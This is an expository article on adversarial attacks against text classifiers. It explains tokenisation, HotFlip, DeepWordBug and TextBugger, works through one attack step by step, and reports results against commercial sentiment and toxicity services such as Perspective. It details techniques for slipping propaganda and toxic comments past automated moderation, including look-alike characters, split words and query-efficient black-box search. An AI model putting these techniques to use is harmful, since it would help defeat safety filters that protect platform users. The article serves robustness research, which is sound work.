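# Adversarial text attacks on sentiment and fake-news classifiers

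## How text classifiers read text and what an adversarial edit is

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of categories. Film and shopping sites use classifiers to sort reviews into positive and negative, which is called sentiment analysis, and social platforms use them to find posts that may be abusive, false or misleading. Most current classifiers are neural networks trained on thousands of labelled examples. Small changes in wording can alter their output even when a human reader would still give the same answer. Researchers call a text changed in this way an adversarial example, and the classifier under attack the victim.

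Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, give an example from BODEGA, their benchmark for misinformation classifiers. A sentence from a news article began "Despite the hysteria of the left" and claimed that the Trump administration had dealt firmly with Russia. Annotators had marked it as propaganda, and a neural network gave it the same label with 94.76% certainty. An attack program called BERT-ATTACK then tried 26 rewordings. The one that worked replaced "Despite" with "Given", and the network then labelled the sentence as not propaganda, with 54.65% certainty. The swap arguably changes the meaning, since "despite" and "given" relate the two halves of the sentence in opposite ways, but the new sentence keeps the loaded word "hysteria" and is no less propagandistic.

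### From text to label

A neural network computes with numbers, so a tokeniser first splits the text into tokens, which may be words, pieces of words, characters or bytes. It looks up each token's integer ID in a fixed list called the vocabulary. Each ID points to a vector, a row of numbers that the network adjusted during training. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the choices involved with the word "dogs". If the tokeniser splits it into "dog" and "s", the model can reuse what it has learned about "dog". If "dogs" has its own entry, one vector has to represent both the animal and the plural.

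Many earlier classifiers used whole words as tokens, while most current ones use subwords. Byte-pair encoding, a common way of building a subword vocabulary, starts from single symbols and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair until the vocabulary reaches a set size. WordPiece, which the language model BERT uses, chooses the merges that most raise the likelihood of the training text. Both methods give common words their own tokens and leave rare words in pieces. A tokeniser built on raw web text may well also have a token for a common misspelling such as "teh".

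The propaganda classifier in the example shows the remaining steps. It uses BERT's tokeniser and gives each token a vector of 32 numbers. Two LSTMs (long short-term memory networks, which work through a sequence one token at a time and carry a running summary along) process the sentence, one forwards and one backwards, and each ends with a summary of 128 numbers. A final layer turns the combined 256 numbers into two scores, *a* for propaganda and *b* for no propaganda. The softmax function converts these into probabilities that add up to one:

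P(propaganda) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

If this probability exceeds a threshold, typically 0.5, the classifier outputs "propaganda". The reported percentages imply that the gap *a* − *b* was about 2.9 for the original sentence and about −0.2 after the edit. An attack succeeds if it moves the probability even slightly across the threshold.

### What a misspelling does

*Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025) recounts that people read misspelled text without much effort. Some writers misspell words on purpose to get past spam filters and content moderation. How much a misspelling harms a classifier's reading of the text depends on the tokeniser.

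A classifier with a whole-word vocabulary gives every string outside it the same entry, "unknown", usually written UNK. *TEXTBUGGER* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack that exploits this, and notes that there are about 26^n possible strings of n letters, far more than any dictionary holds. A typo in "terrible" will therefore almost certainly fall outside the vocabulary, and the classifier will represent the strongest evidence in a negative review with the same vector it uses for every other unknown word.

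Subword tokenisers seldom need UNK because they can build an unfamiliar word from smaller pieces. WordPiece, for example, splits "communicates" into "communicate" and "s". This works badly for typos, which can be split into pieces unrelated to the intended word. Kumar, Makhija and Gupta (2020), in *Noisy Text Data*, give the example of "natuee", a slip for "nature", which becomes "nat", "ue" and "e". They also replaced random characters in film reviews with those on neighbouring keys. BERT's F1 score (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect) fell from 0.93 to 0.79 with 5% of characters changed and to 0.62 with 10%, even though they had trained BERT for the task on equally noisy reviews.

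Those typos were placed at random, but an attacker can choose where to put them. In *Adv-BERT* (2020), one typo in the word with the most influence on BERT's output cut accuracy on film-review sentences from 92.9% to 69.0%, while one in the least influential word cut it only to 91.7%. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, tried every permitted one-character edit until one changed the label. BERT's accuracy dropped from 90.3% to 45.8%, worse than random guessing, and a word-based LSTM's dropped from 79.2% to 58.6%.

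The subword model was more vulnerable than the word-based model, even though it keeps part of a misspelled word. Pruthi and colleagues explain this by the number of options the attacker has. The word-based model turns nearly every misspelling of "beautiful" into the same input, UNK, so trying more misspellings rarely helps the attacker. A subword model turns each misspelling into a different string of fragments, which gives the attacker another chance to cause a wrong answer. The same reasoning applies to their purely character-based model, which fell from 70.3% to 32.6%.

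Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) measured the fragmentation directly in *When Is Noise Response Universal?* They found that changing one character disturbs 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, while deleting a whole word disturbs 1.0 to 1.7. This held, with some variation, for all the tokenisers they tried, including WordPiece and byte-pair encoding. They also corrupted the input of nine models that turn sentences into vectors. With a tenth of the characters replaced, the models kept 51–63% of their score on a test of sentence similarity; with a tenth of the words removed, they kept 87–89%. Part of that gap arises because changing a tenth of all characters hits about four in ten five-letter words, but the tokeniser also contributes. After identical further training, a model that reads single characters kept 70% of its score under the character noise, compared with 49–55% for three subword models.

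Character-based models looked robust in Tao and colleagues' experiment but fragile in that of Pruthi and colleagues. The experiments used different models and also tested different things. Testing with random noise shows how a model handles the average typo, while an attack shows how it handles the worst one, so a model can do well against random noise and still be vulnerable to attack. Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models that differ only in their tokeniser and found that a byte-based tokeniser was among the most robust to ordinary noise, which agrees with Tao and colleagues' result.

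Large language models are still vulnerable to typos, though less so in classification than in other tasks. According to *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025), typos lowered performance in every model family tested. When Alibaba's Qwen models had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, their scores hardly changed at a typo rate of 10%. Their score on mathematical word problems fell from around 40 to around 27 at a typo rate of 70%.

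### The formal definition

Li and colleagues state the attacker's problem like this. Let F be the classifier, x a text and y its correct label. The attacker looks for an altered text x′ such that

F(x′) ≠ y and S(x, x′) ≥ ε,

where S measures how similar two texts are and ε is a lower bound set in advance. Without the bound the problem would be trivial. Anyone can swap a bad review for a good one, and the label will change, as it should.

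The attacker needs the correct label of x′ to still be y. No program can check this reliably, since one that could would be a better classifier than the victim. Attacks therefore use S as a substitute, but S can be high even when the meaning has changed. Li and colleagues noticed that in some sets of word vectors the nearest neighbour of "worst" is "better", because the two words occur in similar contexts. An attack that relied on such vectors would turn a negative review into a positive one and count the new label as a success, even though that label would be correct.

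Pruthi and colleagues do without S. They fix a set A(x) of permitted edits instead: swapping, dropping, inserting or mistyping one character inside a word, never the first or last, and never in short or very common words. A classifier then gets credit for x only if it labels every text in A(x) correctly. Averaged over all texts, this gives its accuracy under attack:

R = E[ min over x′ in A(x) of 1{F(x′) = y} ]

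Here 1{…} equals 1 when the label is right and 0 when it is wrong, so a single successful edit brings the minimum to 0. BERT's 45.8% is this quantity. The figure is meaningful only if the permitted edits don't change the correct label. In a small check, human readers found that 48 of 50 attacked reviews kept their sentiment, compared with 49 of 50 unedited reviews, which suggests that the edits meet this condition.

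Adversarial examples became well known through image recognition, but the idea does not transfer neatly to text. An image is a grid of numbers, so an attacker can shift every pixel by an amount too small to see, in the direction given by the gradient, the slope of the network's output with respect to its input. The smallest edit to a text replaces, adds or removes a whole character, and a step along the gradient usually ends at a point in the vector space where there is no word. Changing one word can also reverse the meaning of a sentence, while changing one pixel can hardly alter what a photograph shows. Pruthi and colleagues remark that all changes to text are perceptible, which leaves some doubt about what should count as an adversarial example. Homoglyphs, characters that look like other characters, come closest to an exception. A Cyrillic "а" looks the same on screen as a Latin "a",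 but the tokeniser receives a different symbol.

### What the attacker knows and wants

The US standards agency NIST (2025) sorts attackers by how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including its architecture and training data, and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker can only send texts, called queries, to the model and see its outputs. A grey-box attacker knows part of the system, for example the architecture but not the trained parameters.

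The attacker's search also depends on whether the system returns a score, such as a probability, or only the final label. In the "Despite" example, BERT-ATTACK could measure how each rewording changed the probability and build on the changes that lowered it. If it had received only labels, every attempt before the successful one would have returned "propaganda", with no indication of what to try next.

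Researchers differ on what counts as a black-box attack. Li and colleagues use the term even when the attacker receives confidence scores. Przybyła and colleagues call their setting grey-box because the attacker gets scores, a general description of the architecture and the training data, but not the parameters. They argue that white-box access is unrealistic because platforms rarely publish their filters and probably update them often, while a pure black box is too strict an assumption because so many developers build on the same few well-known models. They concede that platforms currently reveal almost nothing about their automatic moderation, and that assuming access to scores and unlimited queries is therefore generous to the attacker.

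*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications* (Alsmadi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) follows the usual terminology, in which a targeted attack aims for one particular wrong label and an untargeted attack accepts any wrong label. With only two labels, there is only one wrong answer, so the two kinds of attack are the same. BODEGA therefore defines the terms differently. Its targeted attacks start with non-credible text that the classifier has labelled correctly, and they succeed when the classifier labels the edited text credible. Its untargeted attacks count every change of label in either direction, including edits that happen to correct a classifier's mistake. Such corrections show that the classifier is unstable, but they don't help a propagandist.

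### What credibility classifiers judge

In a review the words themselves carry the label. If the text still reads as a complaint after the edit, it is still negative. Credibility is harder, because the correct label often depends on something outside the text, and what that is differs from task to task. BODEGA includes four:

- **Hyperpartisan news.** The classifier receives a whole article and goes by its style, since it has no means of checking facts. The labels come from journalists who rated the bias of each outlet, and every article inherits the rating of its source.
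- **Propaganda.** The classifier receives one sentence. Annotators had marked 14 techniques, flag-waving among them, in 371 newspaper articles.
- **Fact checking.** The input is a claim together with passages from Wikipedia, and the label records whether the passages support the claim or refute it.
- **Rumours.** The input is a thread from Twitter, the first post and the replies run together, and the question is whether the thread began with a rumour, that is, with information from no reliable source.

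An edit that preserves the correct label in one of these tasks can change it in another. In a long partisan article about the Syrian war, BERT-ATTACK changed "east Aleppo" to "south Aleppo", and the classifier's label flipped. The edit introduced an error, but the article's style and publisher stayed the same, so the original label was still correct and the attack succeeded. In the fact-checking task, the program changed a true claim, that *Hannah and Her Sisters* is an American film of 1986, by giving the year as 1987. The evidence beside it still read 1986, so the claim was now false. If the classifier had judged the original correctly, its new answer was also correct, and the edit had not fooled it. Przybyła and colleagues count this case as a failure, although their automatic score had placed it among the 20 best attacks on that task. An edit can just as easily make a false claim true,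 for example when someone corrects the year to get the claim past a filter.

The attacker in BODEGA may also edit the Wikipedia evidence and other people's replies. This has some basis in practice, since vandals alter Wikipedia and anyone can reply to a post from an anonymous account.

### Two meanings of transfer

"Transfer" has two meanings in writing on adversarial text. It can mean that a method carries over to a new task, as when someone uses an attack developed on film reviews to generate new examples against a fake-news detector. BODEGA does this with eight existing attacks. It can also mean that a finished example, made against one model, changes the label given by another model that the attacker never queried. This property, usually called transferability, matters most to attackers with little access to their target. They can train a substitute model, attack it with full knowledge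 of how it works, and send only the resulting examples to the target. A method can carry over to a new task even if none of its examples works on a second model.

Adversarial text made to fool one model sometimes fools others, but often it doesn't. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a survey, noted that text attacks are much less effective on another model or dataset. Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, measured the loss across 63 models. They attacked each model by replacing words with synonyms, then tested 500 successful examples on the other models. On a set of news articles sorted by topic, examples made against LSTMs changed the output of BERT-family models 19% of the time, and examples made against BERT-family models changed the output of LSTMs 36% of the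 time. Even between one LSTM and another, the rate was only 45%.

Yuan and colleagues then varied one feature of the models at a time. Differences in tokenisation reduced transfer more than differences in architecture, word vectors or depth. An attacker who builds a substitute should therefore start by matching the victim's tokeniser. This is often easy, because BERT's tokeniser is public and even the small LSTM that "Given" pushed over the threshold uses it.

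## TextBugger: finding the words that matter and altering them

Attack programs such as TextBugger, which Li and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in 2019, estimate which words a classifier relies on and alter only those, because testing every possible change would take too many queries. In a review of 200 five-letter words, replacing one letter at a time with each of the 25 others gives 25,000 texts, and each requires a query. An attacker who needs several typos at once can't try all the combinations. Earlier programs had already used the main methods of estimating which words matter, HotFlip with gradients and DeepWordBug with queries.

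### HotFlip and DeepWordBug

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, attacked a news classifier that reads single characters, with full knowledge of how it works. The classifier receives each character as a one-hot vector, a row of zeros with a single 1 in the slot for that character. Replacing the letter a with the letter b moves the 1 from one slot to another. Let J be the loss, a number that rises as the classifier's confidence in the correct label falls. The gradient contains, for every slot, the rate at which J changes with the number in that slot. For character j of word i, the expected effect of the replacement is

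ΔJ ≈ ∂J/∂x_ij(b) − ∂J/∂x_ij(a)

One forward and one backward pass through the network produce all these rates, so the program can compare every replacement by subtraction instead of running the classifier on each. It treats an insertion or a deletion as a series of replacements, since the later letters of the word all shift by one place. In one news item, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the label from World (57% confidence) to Science/Technology (95% confidence).

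The formula is only an approximation, because a gradient describes the effect of very small changes and a replacement changes a number from 0 to 1. HotFlip recomputes the gradient after each change and uses a beam search, which keeps the ten most promising altered texts at each step instead of only the best one. When allowed to change up to 10% of the characters, it made the classifier give a wrong label with at least 90% confidence for more than nine in ten items.

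Whole words proved much harder to replace. In attacking a sentiment classifier that reads words, Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced a word only with one that had a similar vector and the same part of speech, and they did not replace stop-words (very common words such as "the" and "of"). Under these rules, one or two replacements flipped the label of only 41 reviews, 2% of those the classifier had labelled correctly. Character edits need no such rules because a reader can usually recover the intended word.

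*Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) introduced DeepWordBug, a program that needs no gradient. It measures how much each word matters by sending modified texts to the classifier and comparing the scores. One measure replaces the word with the "unknown" token and records how far the score falls. A second compares the score of the text up to and including the word with the score of the text before it. A third compares the score of the text from the word onwards with the score of the text after it, and a fourth is a weighted sum of the second and third. The program then works through the words from most to least important, and swaps, substitutes, deletes or inserts a random letter in each until it reaches a fixed limit on character edits.

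How the words are ranked affects the attack's success far more than the kind of edit. On Yelp reviews with a budget of 30 edits, altering randomly chosen words cut the accuracy of a word-based LSTM only from 95.9% to 95.4%. Altering the words with the largest gradients cut it to 88.4%, and altering the words ranked highest by the third measure cut it to 34.5%. Gao and colleagues found little difference between the types of edit, because nearly all of them turn the word into the same "unknown" entry. The budget was generous, though, since the reviews average 130 words and 30 edits can misspell almost a quarter of the text. The program chooses its edits at random and, in the published pseudocode, keeps editing until the budget is gone, without checking whether the label has already changed.

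### How TextBugger ranks words

TextBugger has two versions, one for attackers who can compute gradients and one for those who can't. The versions differ mainly in how they rank the words.

The white-box version takes the partial derivative of the classifier's confidence in the correct class y with respect to each word:

C(x_i) = ∂F_y(x) / ∂x_i

Here F_y(x) is the confidence that text x belongs to class y, and x_i is its i-th word. TextBugger sorts the words by this value and starts with the highest. An attacker who wants one particular wrong label can use the derivative of that label's confidence instead.

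A word enters the network as a vector, so the derivative in the formula is also a vector. The program has to turn it into a single number before it can rank the words, but Li and colleagues don't specify how. The software library TextAttack has its own gradient ranking, which adds up the absolute values. The gradient may also be a poor guide, since it did badly in Gao and colleagues' test. It describes the effect of a slight change to the word's vector, while a typo replaces the vector with a quite different one. TextBugger can partly make up for a poor ranking because it measures the real effect of each edit before choosing one.

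In the black-box version, the attacker sends texts to a service and receives confidence scores. Commercial services limit free use, so Li and colleagues wanted to avoid testing every word. They reasoned that most sentences in a review describe facts and only a few express an opinion. The program splits the text into sentences and sends each one to the classifier separately. It drops every sentence whose label differs from the whole text's, then sorts the rest by the classifier's confidence in the original label.

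Within a sentence, the program deletes one word at a time and records the loss of confidence:

C(w_j) = F_y(w_1, …, w_m) − F_y(w_1, …, w_(j−1), w_(j+1), …, w_m)

The first term is the confidence on the full text, and the second is the confidence with word j removed. If removing the word lowers confidence from 0.9 to 0.6, the word scores 0.3. A word that reduces the confidence, such as "funny" in a negative review, gets a negative score and goes to the bottom of the ranking.

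The sentence step saves queries, but it can discard useful words. One of the reviews that Li and colleagues attacked opens with "I love these awful 80's summer camp movies". A classifier might well label that sentence positive on its own. The black-box program would then skip the sentence and never alter "awful", even if the word contributes to the full review's negative label. If every sentence on its own gets the opposite label from the full review, the program has no words to attack.

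### The five edits

For each word it selects, TextBugger generates several candidate edits, which Li and colleagues call "bugs". Four of the edits change characters and one replaces the whole word. The last column shows Li and colleagues' examples for "foolish".

| Edit | What it does | Limits | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert | Puts a space inside the word | Words of fewer than six characters | f oolish |
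| Delete | Removes a random character | Never the first or last | folish |
| Swap | Exchanges two adjacent letters | Words of more than four letters; never the first or last letter | fooilsh |
| Substitute a character | Uses a look-alike (0 for o, 1 for l, @ for a) or a neighbouring key (n for m) | None | fo0lish |
| Substitute the word | Uses one of the five nearest neighbours among the GloVe word vectors | None | silly |

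The length rule for spaces exists because a longer word might split into two real words, but the published examples break it. "Foolish" has seven letters, and so do "awfully" and "cliches", which appear in the same table as "awfull y" and "clich es". An example against Perspective, Google's toxicity service, also breaks the swap rule. It exchanges the last two letters of a four-letter swear word, so the word is too short and its last letter moves. It is therefore unclear whether the program enforced these limits in the experiments, and anyone who rebuilds it from the paper has to choose between the rules and the examples.

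An inserted space works slightly differently from a typo because many programs split text at spaces and treat "we ak" as two words.

Word substitution relies on GloVe, a public set of word vectors in which each word is a list of 300 numbers. Li and colleagues chose it because they had found that another set, word2vec, places opposites such as "worst" and "better" close together. GloVe can do this too, and it gives a word the same vector in every sentence, so Li and colleagues go too far in describing it as context-aware and its neighbours as guaranteed to be similar in meaning. A neighbour can also be the same word capitalised, as in one successful attack that replaced "no" with "No", which changes nothing for a reader. Li and colleagues suspect that the capitalised form counts as a separate word in GloVe.

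### Choosing an edit and stopping

TextBugger tries each candidate edit in the text and keeps the one that most lowers the classifier's confidence in the correct label. The white-box version makes the same comparison, so gradients reduce the work of ranking words but not of testing edits. DeepWordBug picks its edit at random, which Li and colleagues give as one reason it has to alter more words.

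After each edit the program checks whether the new text is still close enough to the original. It uses the Universal Sentence Encoder, a neural network that turns a text into a vector. If p is the vector of the original and q that of the altered text, their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

S(p, q) = p · q / (‖p‖ ‖q‖)

Vectors that point the same way score 1. If the text scores below 0.8, the attack fails. If it scores at least 0.8 and the label has changed, the attack succeeds. If the label hasn't changed, the program goes on to the next word.

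The procedure is greedy, meaning it takes the best option at each step and never goes back. The similarity check comes after the choice of edit, so if the strongest candidate pushes the text below 0.8, the attack fails without trying the second strongest, which might have passed. The check is also looser for long texts. Li and colleagues found that attacks on longer reviews tended to alter more words on two of three services, yet similarity didn't fall, because each altered word was a smaller share of the text.

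### A worked example

For example, the classifier labels the review "The plot was terrible and the acting weak" negative with confidence 0.96. All the numbers in this example are invented.

The review has only one sentence, so the program has no choice to make in the sentence step. It then deletes each of the eight words in turn. Deleting "terrible" lowers the confidence to 0.70, and deleting "weak" lowers it to 0.85, so these words score 0.26 and 0.11. Deleting any of the other six makes less difference.

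The program starts with "terrible". The word is too long for an inserted space, which leaves four edits. Deleting a letter gives "terrble" (0.66), swapping two letters gives "terirble" (0.68), substituting a look-alike character gives "terrib1e" (0.62), and substituting a neighbouring word gives "horrible" (0.94). The program keeps "terrib1e", which has the lowest score. The similarity of 0.93 is high enough, but the label is still negative.

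TextBugger next alters "weak", which is too short for a swap but can be split with a space. The candidates, with the resulting confidence in the negative label, are "we ak" (0.41), "wek" (0.55), "we@k" (0.52) and "feeble" (0.60). Only "we ak" lowers the confidence below one half, and the similarity stays at 0.87. The classifier now labels "The plot was terrib1e and the acting we ak" positive, so the attack ends.

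The misspelling "terrib1e" lowered confidence to 0.62, while removing the word lowered it only to 0.70. This can happen because the classifier still processes the replacement, which may push towards the other label. Deleting "weak" from the original lowered confidence by 0.11, but splitting it after the first edit lowered confidence by 0.21. The difference is mostly due to the softmax function, which flattens out near 0 and 1. Measured by the gap between the two raw scores, the deletion had the larger effect, about 1.4 against 0.9. An important word can therefore look unimportant in the ranking when the classifier's confidence is very high.

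The attack took 17 queries:

- one for the original text
- eight for the deletions
- four for the versions of "terrible"
- four for the versions of "weak"

This counts one neighbouring word per edit. Testing all five neighbours each time would add eight queries and bring the total to 25.

### Does the cost grow more slowly than the text?

Li and colleagues state in their abstract that the cost of an attack is "sub-linear to the text length", meaning that it grows more slowly than in proportion to the text. They give no derivation, but the steps of the black-box version are simple enough to count. For a text with several sentences, the number of queries is

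Q = 1 + s + r + c·k

where s is the number of sentences, r the number of words the program ranks, c the number of candidates for each altered word, and k the number of altered words. The table applies this to sentences of 20 words, with four altered words and five candidates for each.

| Words in the text | Queries if it ranks one sentence | Queries if it ranks every sentence | Queries without the sentence step |
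|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 46 | 126 | 121 |
| 200 | 51 | 231 | 221 |
| 400 | 61 | 441 | 421 |

If the attack can finish within one sentence, a text four times as long needs only a third more queries. The number of queries still grows linearly with length, but slowly, because the program queries each sentence once. If the program has to rank the words in every sentence, the sentence step adds a few queries and saves none.

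The published pseudocode implies the case that takes the least work. It alters every word of the top sentence before it moves to the next, so an attack that needs four edits would normally stay in one sentence. But in a published example that fooled Amazon's sentiment service, the program altered "Unfortunately" and "terrible" in one sentence and "weak" in the next, and left all the words between them alone. The actual program must have done something that the pseudocode leaves out, perhaps skipping words whose edits had little effect. Whatever the reason, it reached a second sentence after very few edits, so the work a real attack takes probably lies between the first two columns.

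The paper's evidence is a plot of attack time against review length for three services, covering reviews of up to 200 words. For Google and Microsoft, the time rose with length, though Li and colleagues write in their conference slides that it "increases slightly". For IBM, it rose up to about 60 words and then fluctuated. The total length of the sentences that the program altered on IBM's service also stopped growing at around 60 words, as one would expect if the program usually finished after a few sentences. Over this range, the attack appears to take less time per word as reviews get longer. The plot doesn't cover long news articles, and time in seconds also depends on how fast each service responds.

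### The version in TextAttack

Many later studies didn't use the original program. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) introduced a Python library that rebuilds 16 published attacks from shared parts. Each attack, or "recipe", combines a goal (such as any wrong label), a set of constraints, a way of generating edits and a search method. This makes it easy to run different attacks on the same classifier and data, which was difficult when every attack had its own code. But a rebuilt attack may differ from the original wherever the shared parts do, and the TextBugger recipe differs in several ways.

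TextAttack's TextBugger recipe has no sentence step. Its current code deletes each eligible word from the whole text in turn, using one query per word, and ranks all the words together. On long texts, this loses the reduction in queries that Li and colleagues designed the sentence step to achieve. A later option limits the queries by ranking only a set number of words from the start of the text, but it leaves the rest of the text unchanged. To rank words, the recipe that Morris and colleagues printed in 2020 replaced each word with an "unknown" token, as DeepWordBug does, while the current one deletes it, as TextBugger does. Two studies that both ran "TextBugger from TextAttack" may therefore have ranked words differently.

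The recipe also protects stop-words from changes, as do all the recipes in the 2020 paper. Li and colleagues had kept stop-words in their texts because they saw that these words affect the classifier's predictions. Common lists of stop-words include "no", so the library would probably not make the change from "no" to "No" that helped the original attack fool a classifier. But protecting stop-words avoids careless changes to "no" or "not", which can reverse the meaning of a sentence. In the invented review, it leaves only "plot", "terrible", "acting" and "weak" to rank, which takes four queries instead of eight.

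The edits in TextAttack's recipe also differ slightly from those in the original paper. For character substitution, the recipe uses only look-alikes. The library has an edit for neighbouring keys, but this recipe doesn't call it, although a comment in the code still quotes the paper's sentence mentioning both. The recipe keeps the first and last letters in place but sets no word-length limit for inserting spaces, so it can split a seven-letter word. The paper's rule forbids this, although its own examples do it. For word substitution, TextAttack replaces GloVe with counter-fitted vectors, adjusted to bring synonyms closer together and push opposites apart. This addresses the "worst" and "better" problem more directly than the switch from word2vec to GloVe did.

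TextAttack measures similarity by the angle between the two vectors rather than its cosine, using the formula 1 − θ/π, where θ is the angle in radians. A score of 0.8 corresponds to 36 degrees, which has a cosine of 0.81, so its threshold is almost identical to the original's. A more important difference is that the original ends the whole attack when a text fails the similarity test, whereas TextAttack removes the failing candidates from the list and can continue with the others.

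The library's version can reach every sentence and continues after a failed similarity check, which should raise its success rate, but it can't alter stop-words and has fewer character substitutions to choose from, which should lower it. The code alone doesn't show which effect is larger. Morris and colleagues compared several of their rebuilt attacks with the results in the original papers, and the figures sometimes differed considerably. For example, their version of DeepWordBug flipped 83.4% of the labels an LSTM gave to news items, compared with a published 72.5%. They ran no such comparison for TextBugger, so success rates from the library's version are not directly comparable with those that Li and colleagues reported.

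## TextBugger against commercial sentiment and toxicity services

In 2018, Li and colleagues ran the original TextBugger program against publicly available commercial classifiers and three classifiers they had trained themselves. It changed the label of every film review in the test on some services, and about two thirds of the labels on the most resistant ones. Several of the services have since closed or changed their models, so these figures describe them only as they were in 2018.

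### Texts and victims

The texts came from three public datasets. IMDB contains 50,000 film reviews averaging 216 words, half for training and half for testing. The Rotten Tomatoes set has 10,662 sentences and snippets from reviews, averaging 32 words. For toxicity, Li and colleagues used Wikipedia comments from a Kaggle competition, in which human raters had marked insults, threats, obscenity and the like. They merged these categories into one, dropped comments of more than 200 words, and kept 12,630 toxic and 12,630 non-toxic comments, averaging 55 words.

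The white-box version of TextBugger attacked three classifiers that Li and colleagues had trained themselves: logistic regression (a simple linear model), a convolutional network (CNN) and an LSTM. The black-box version attacked ten sentiment classifiers and five toxicity classifiers. Li and colleagues describe all 15 as real-world online systems, which slightly overstates how many were. Two of them are fastText, a free program from Facebook. Li and colleagues trained one of those two, along with IBM's Natural Language Classifier, on the Kaggle comments. Excluding fastText and the IBM classifier, twelve were services with a model that the provider had trained.

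### Film reviews

On the models Li and colleagues trained themselves, TextBugger flipped between 80% and 95% of the sentiment labels. Against logistic regression on IMDB, it flipped 95.2% by altering 4.9% of the words, about ten in an average review. As a control, Li and colleagues altered 10% of the words in each text at random, which flipped under 3% of the labels on every model and dataset. They don't describe how the control edited those words, so it's unclear how much of TextBugger's advantage comes from choosing which words to alter and how much from testing several edits on each.

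The table gives the results for the ten sentiment classifiers, in order of success on IMDB.

| Classifier | IMDB: labels flipped | IMDB: words changed | IMDB: labels flipped by DeepWordBug | Rotten Tomatoes: labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 100% | 1.2% | 68.1% | 95.7% |
| Microsoft Azure | 100% | 5.7% | 56.3% | 96.8% |
| TextProcessing | 97.2% | 8.9% | 57.3% | 87.0% |
| IBM Watson | 97.1% | 8.6% | 34.5% | 98.8% |
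| TheySay | 94.3% | 4.1% | 9.5% | 90.2% |
| ParallelDots | 92.0% | 2.2% | 79.6% | 91.7% |
| Aylien | 90.0% | 1.4% | 63.8% | 94.1% |
| fastText | 85.4% | 5.0% | 67.0% | 65.5% |
| Google Cloud | 70.1% | 1.9% | 43.6% | 86.9% |
| Mashape | 65.7% | 6.1% | 31.1% | 94.8% |

TextBugger fooled Amazon's service with the least work, altering fewer than three words per review and taking 4.61 seconds. In the published Amazon example, three edits ("Unf0rtunately", "terrib1e" and "wea k") changed the label from negative with 100% confidence to positive with 89%.

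Some of these classifiers made many mistakes without any attack. ParallelDots labelled only 54.5% of the Rotten Tomatoes texts correctly, and random guessing would get about half right, so flipping its labels is weak evidence of the attack's strength. Amazon labelled 75.3% of the IMDB reviews correctly. The attack's 100% success rate against Microsoft is stronger evidence, because that service had labelled 89.6% of the unaltered reviews correctly.

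Li and colleagues also don't say how many texts each percentage is based on. DeepWordBug took an average of 813 seconds per review on ParallelDots, so attacking all 25,000 IMDB test reviews one after another would have taken about 235 days. They must have used a sample on at least the slower services. A rate of 100% on 50 reviews would be weaker evidence than the same rate on 5,000.

### The comparison with DeepWordBug

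TextBugger beat DeepWordBug on every service, but the two programs had different rules for when to stop changing words. DeepWordBug altered 10% of the words in every text, about 22 in an average IMDB review, while TextBugger stopped as soon as the label flipped.

The shares of words changed are therefore not comparable, because DeepWordBug was set to change 10% of the words, while TextBugger's share was measured after the attack. DeepWordBug might have needed far fewer words if it had checked the label after each edit. The comparison of success rates favors TextBugger, which had no cap and could change more than 10% of a text when the label was hard to flip. Against Aylien's toxicity detector, it changed 32% of the words on average, about three times DeepWordBug's limit, and flipped 68.4% of the labels, compared with 53.1% for DeepWordBug. A fair test would have given both programs the same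 limit.

The unequal rules can't explain the whole gap, though. On Google's sentiment service, TextBugger changed an average of 1.9% of the words, so few texts could have had more than 10% changed. It still flipped 70.1% of the labels, compared with 43.6% for the baseline.

TextBugger was also faster. On Google, it was eight times as fast with IMDB reviews but only 2.5 times as fast with the short Rotten Tomatoes texts. Its speed advantage was smaller on the short texts for eight of the ten classifiers. This fits TextBugger's design, because its sentence step saves queries only when a text has several sentences.

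### Toxic comments

The attack succeeded less often against toxicity classifiers. It flipped 58.2% of the labels on fastText, 60.1% on Perspective (run by Google's subsidiary Jigsaw), 61.8% on IBM's classifier, 68.4% on Aylien and 82.1% on ParallelDots. This is probably because a review is negative on balance, so a few edits can change its label, while a single undisguised insult can keep a comment toxic. Perspective, which labelled 98.7% of the unaltered comments correctly, also had an advantage because Jigsaw had run the Kaggle competition and knew this kind of comment well.

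Li and colleagues had to choose what counts as a flip on Perspective, because the service returns only a toxicity score from 0 to 1. They treated a score of 0.22 as a "non-toxic" verdict with 78% confidence, in effect setting the threshold at 0.5. Websites and researchers choose their own thresholds. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service and found that the choice of threshold was often arbitrary and unreported. A site that held back everything above 0.2 would still have caught the comment that scored 0.22, while a site with a threshold of 0.8 would have been easier to get past than the 60.1% suggests.

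### Which edits worked

TextBugger keeps the most damaging edit for each word, so the mix of edits in its successful texts roughly shows which edits each classifier is most vulnerable to. Inserting a space inside a word was the most common edit against Microsoft and Amazon. Substituting a character, such as a 1 for an l, was the most common against IBM Watson and fastText, as well as all five toxicity classifiers. Deleted letters and replaced words were less common.

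Li and colleagues attribute the success of substituted characters to the text that developers use to build word vectors. People often drop and swap letters in such text, so "awfuly" may well have a vector, whereas "awfu1ly" probably does not and is treated as an unknown word. This doesn't explain why inserting spaces worked so well on two services. Its lead there is even more striking if the program followed its length rule, which barred it from splitting longer words such as "terrible".

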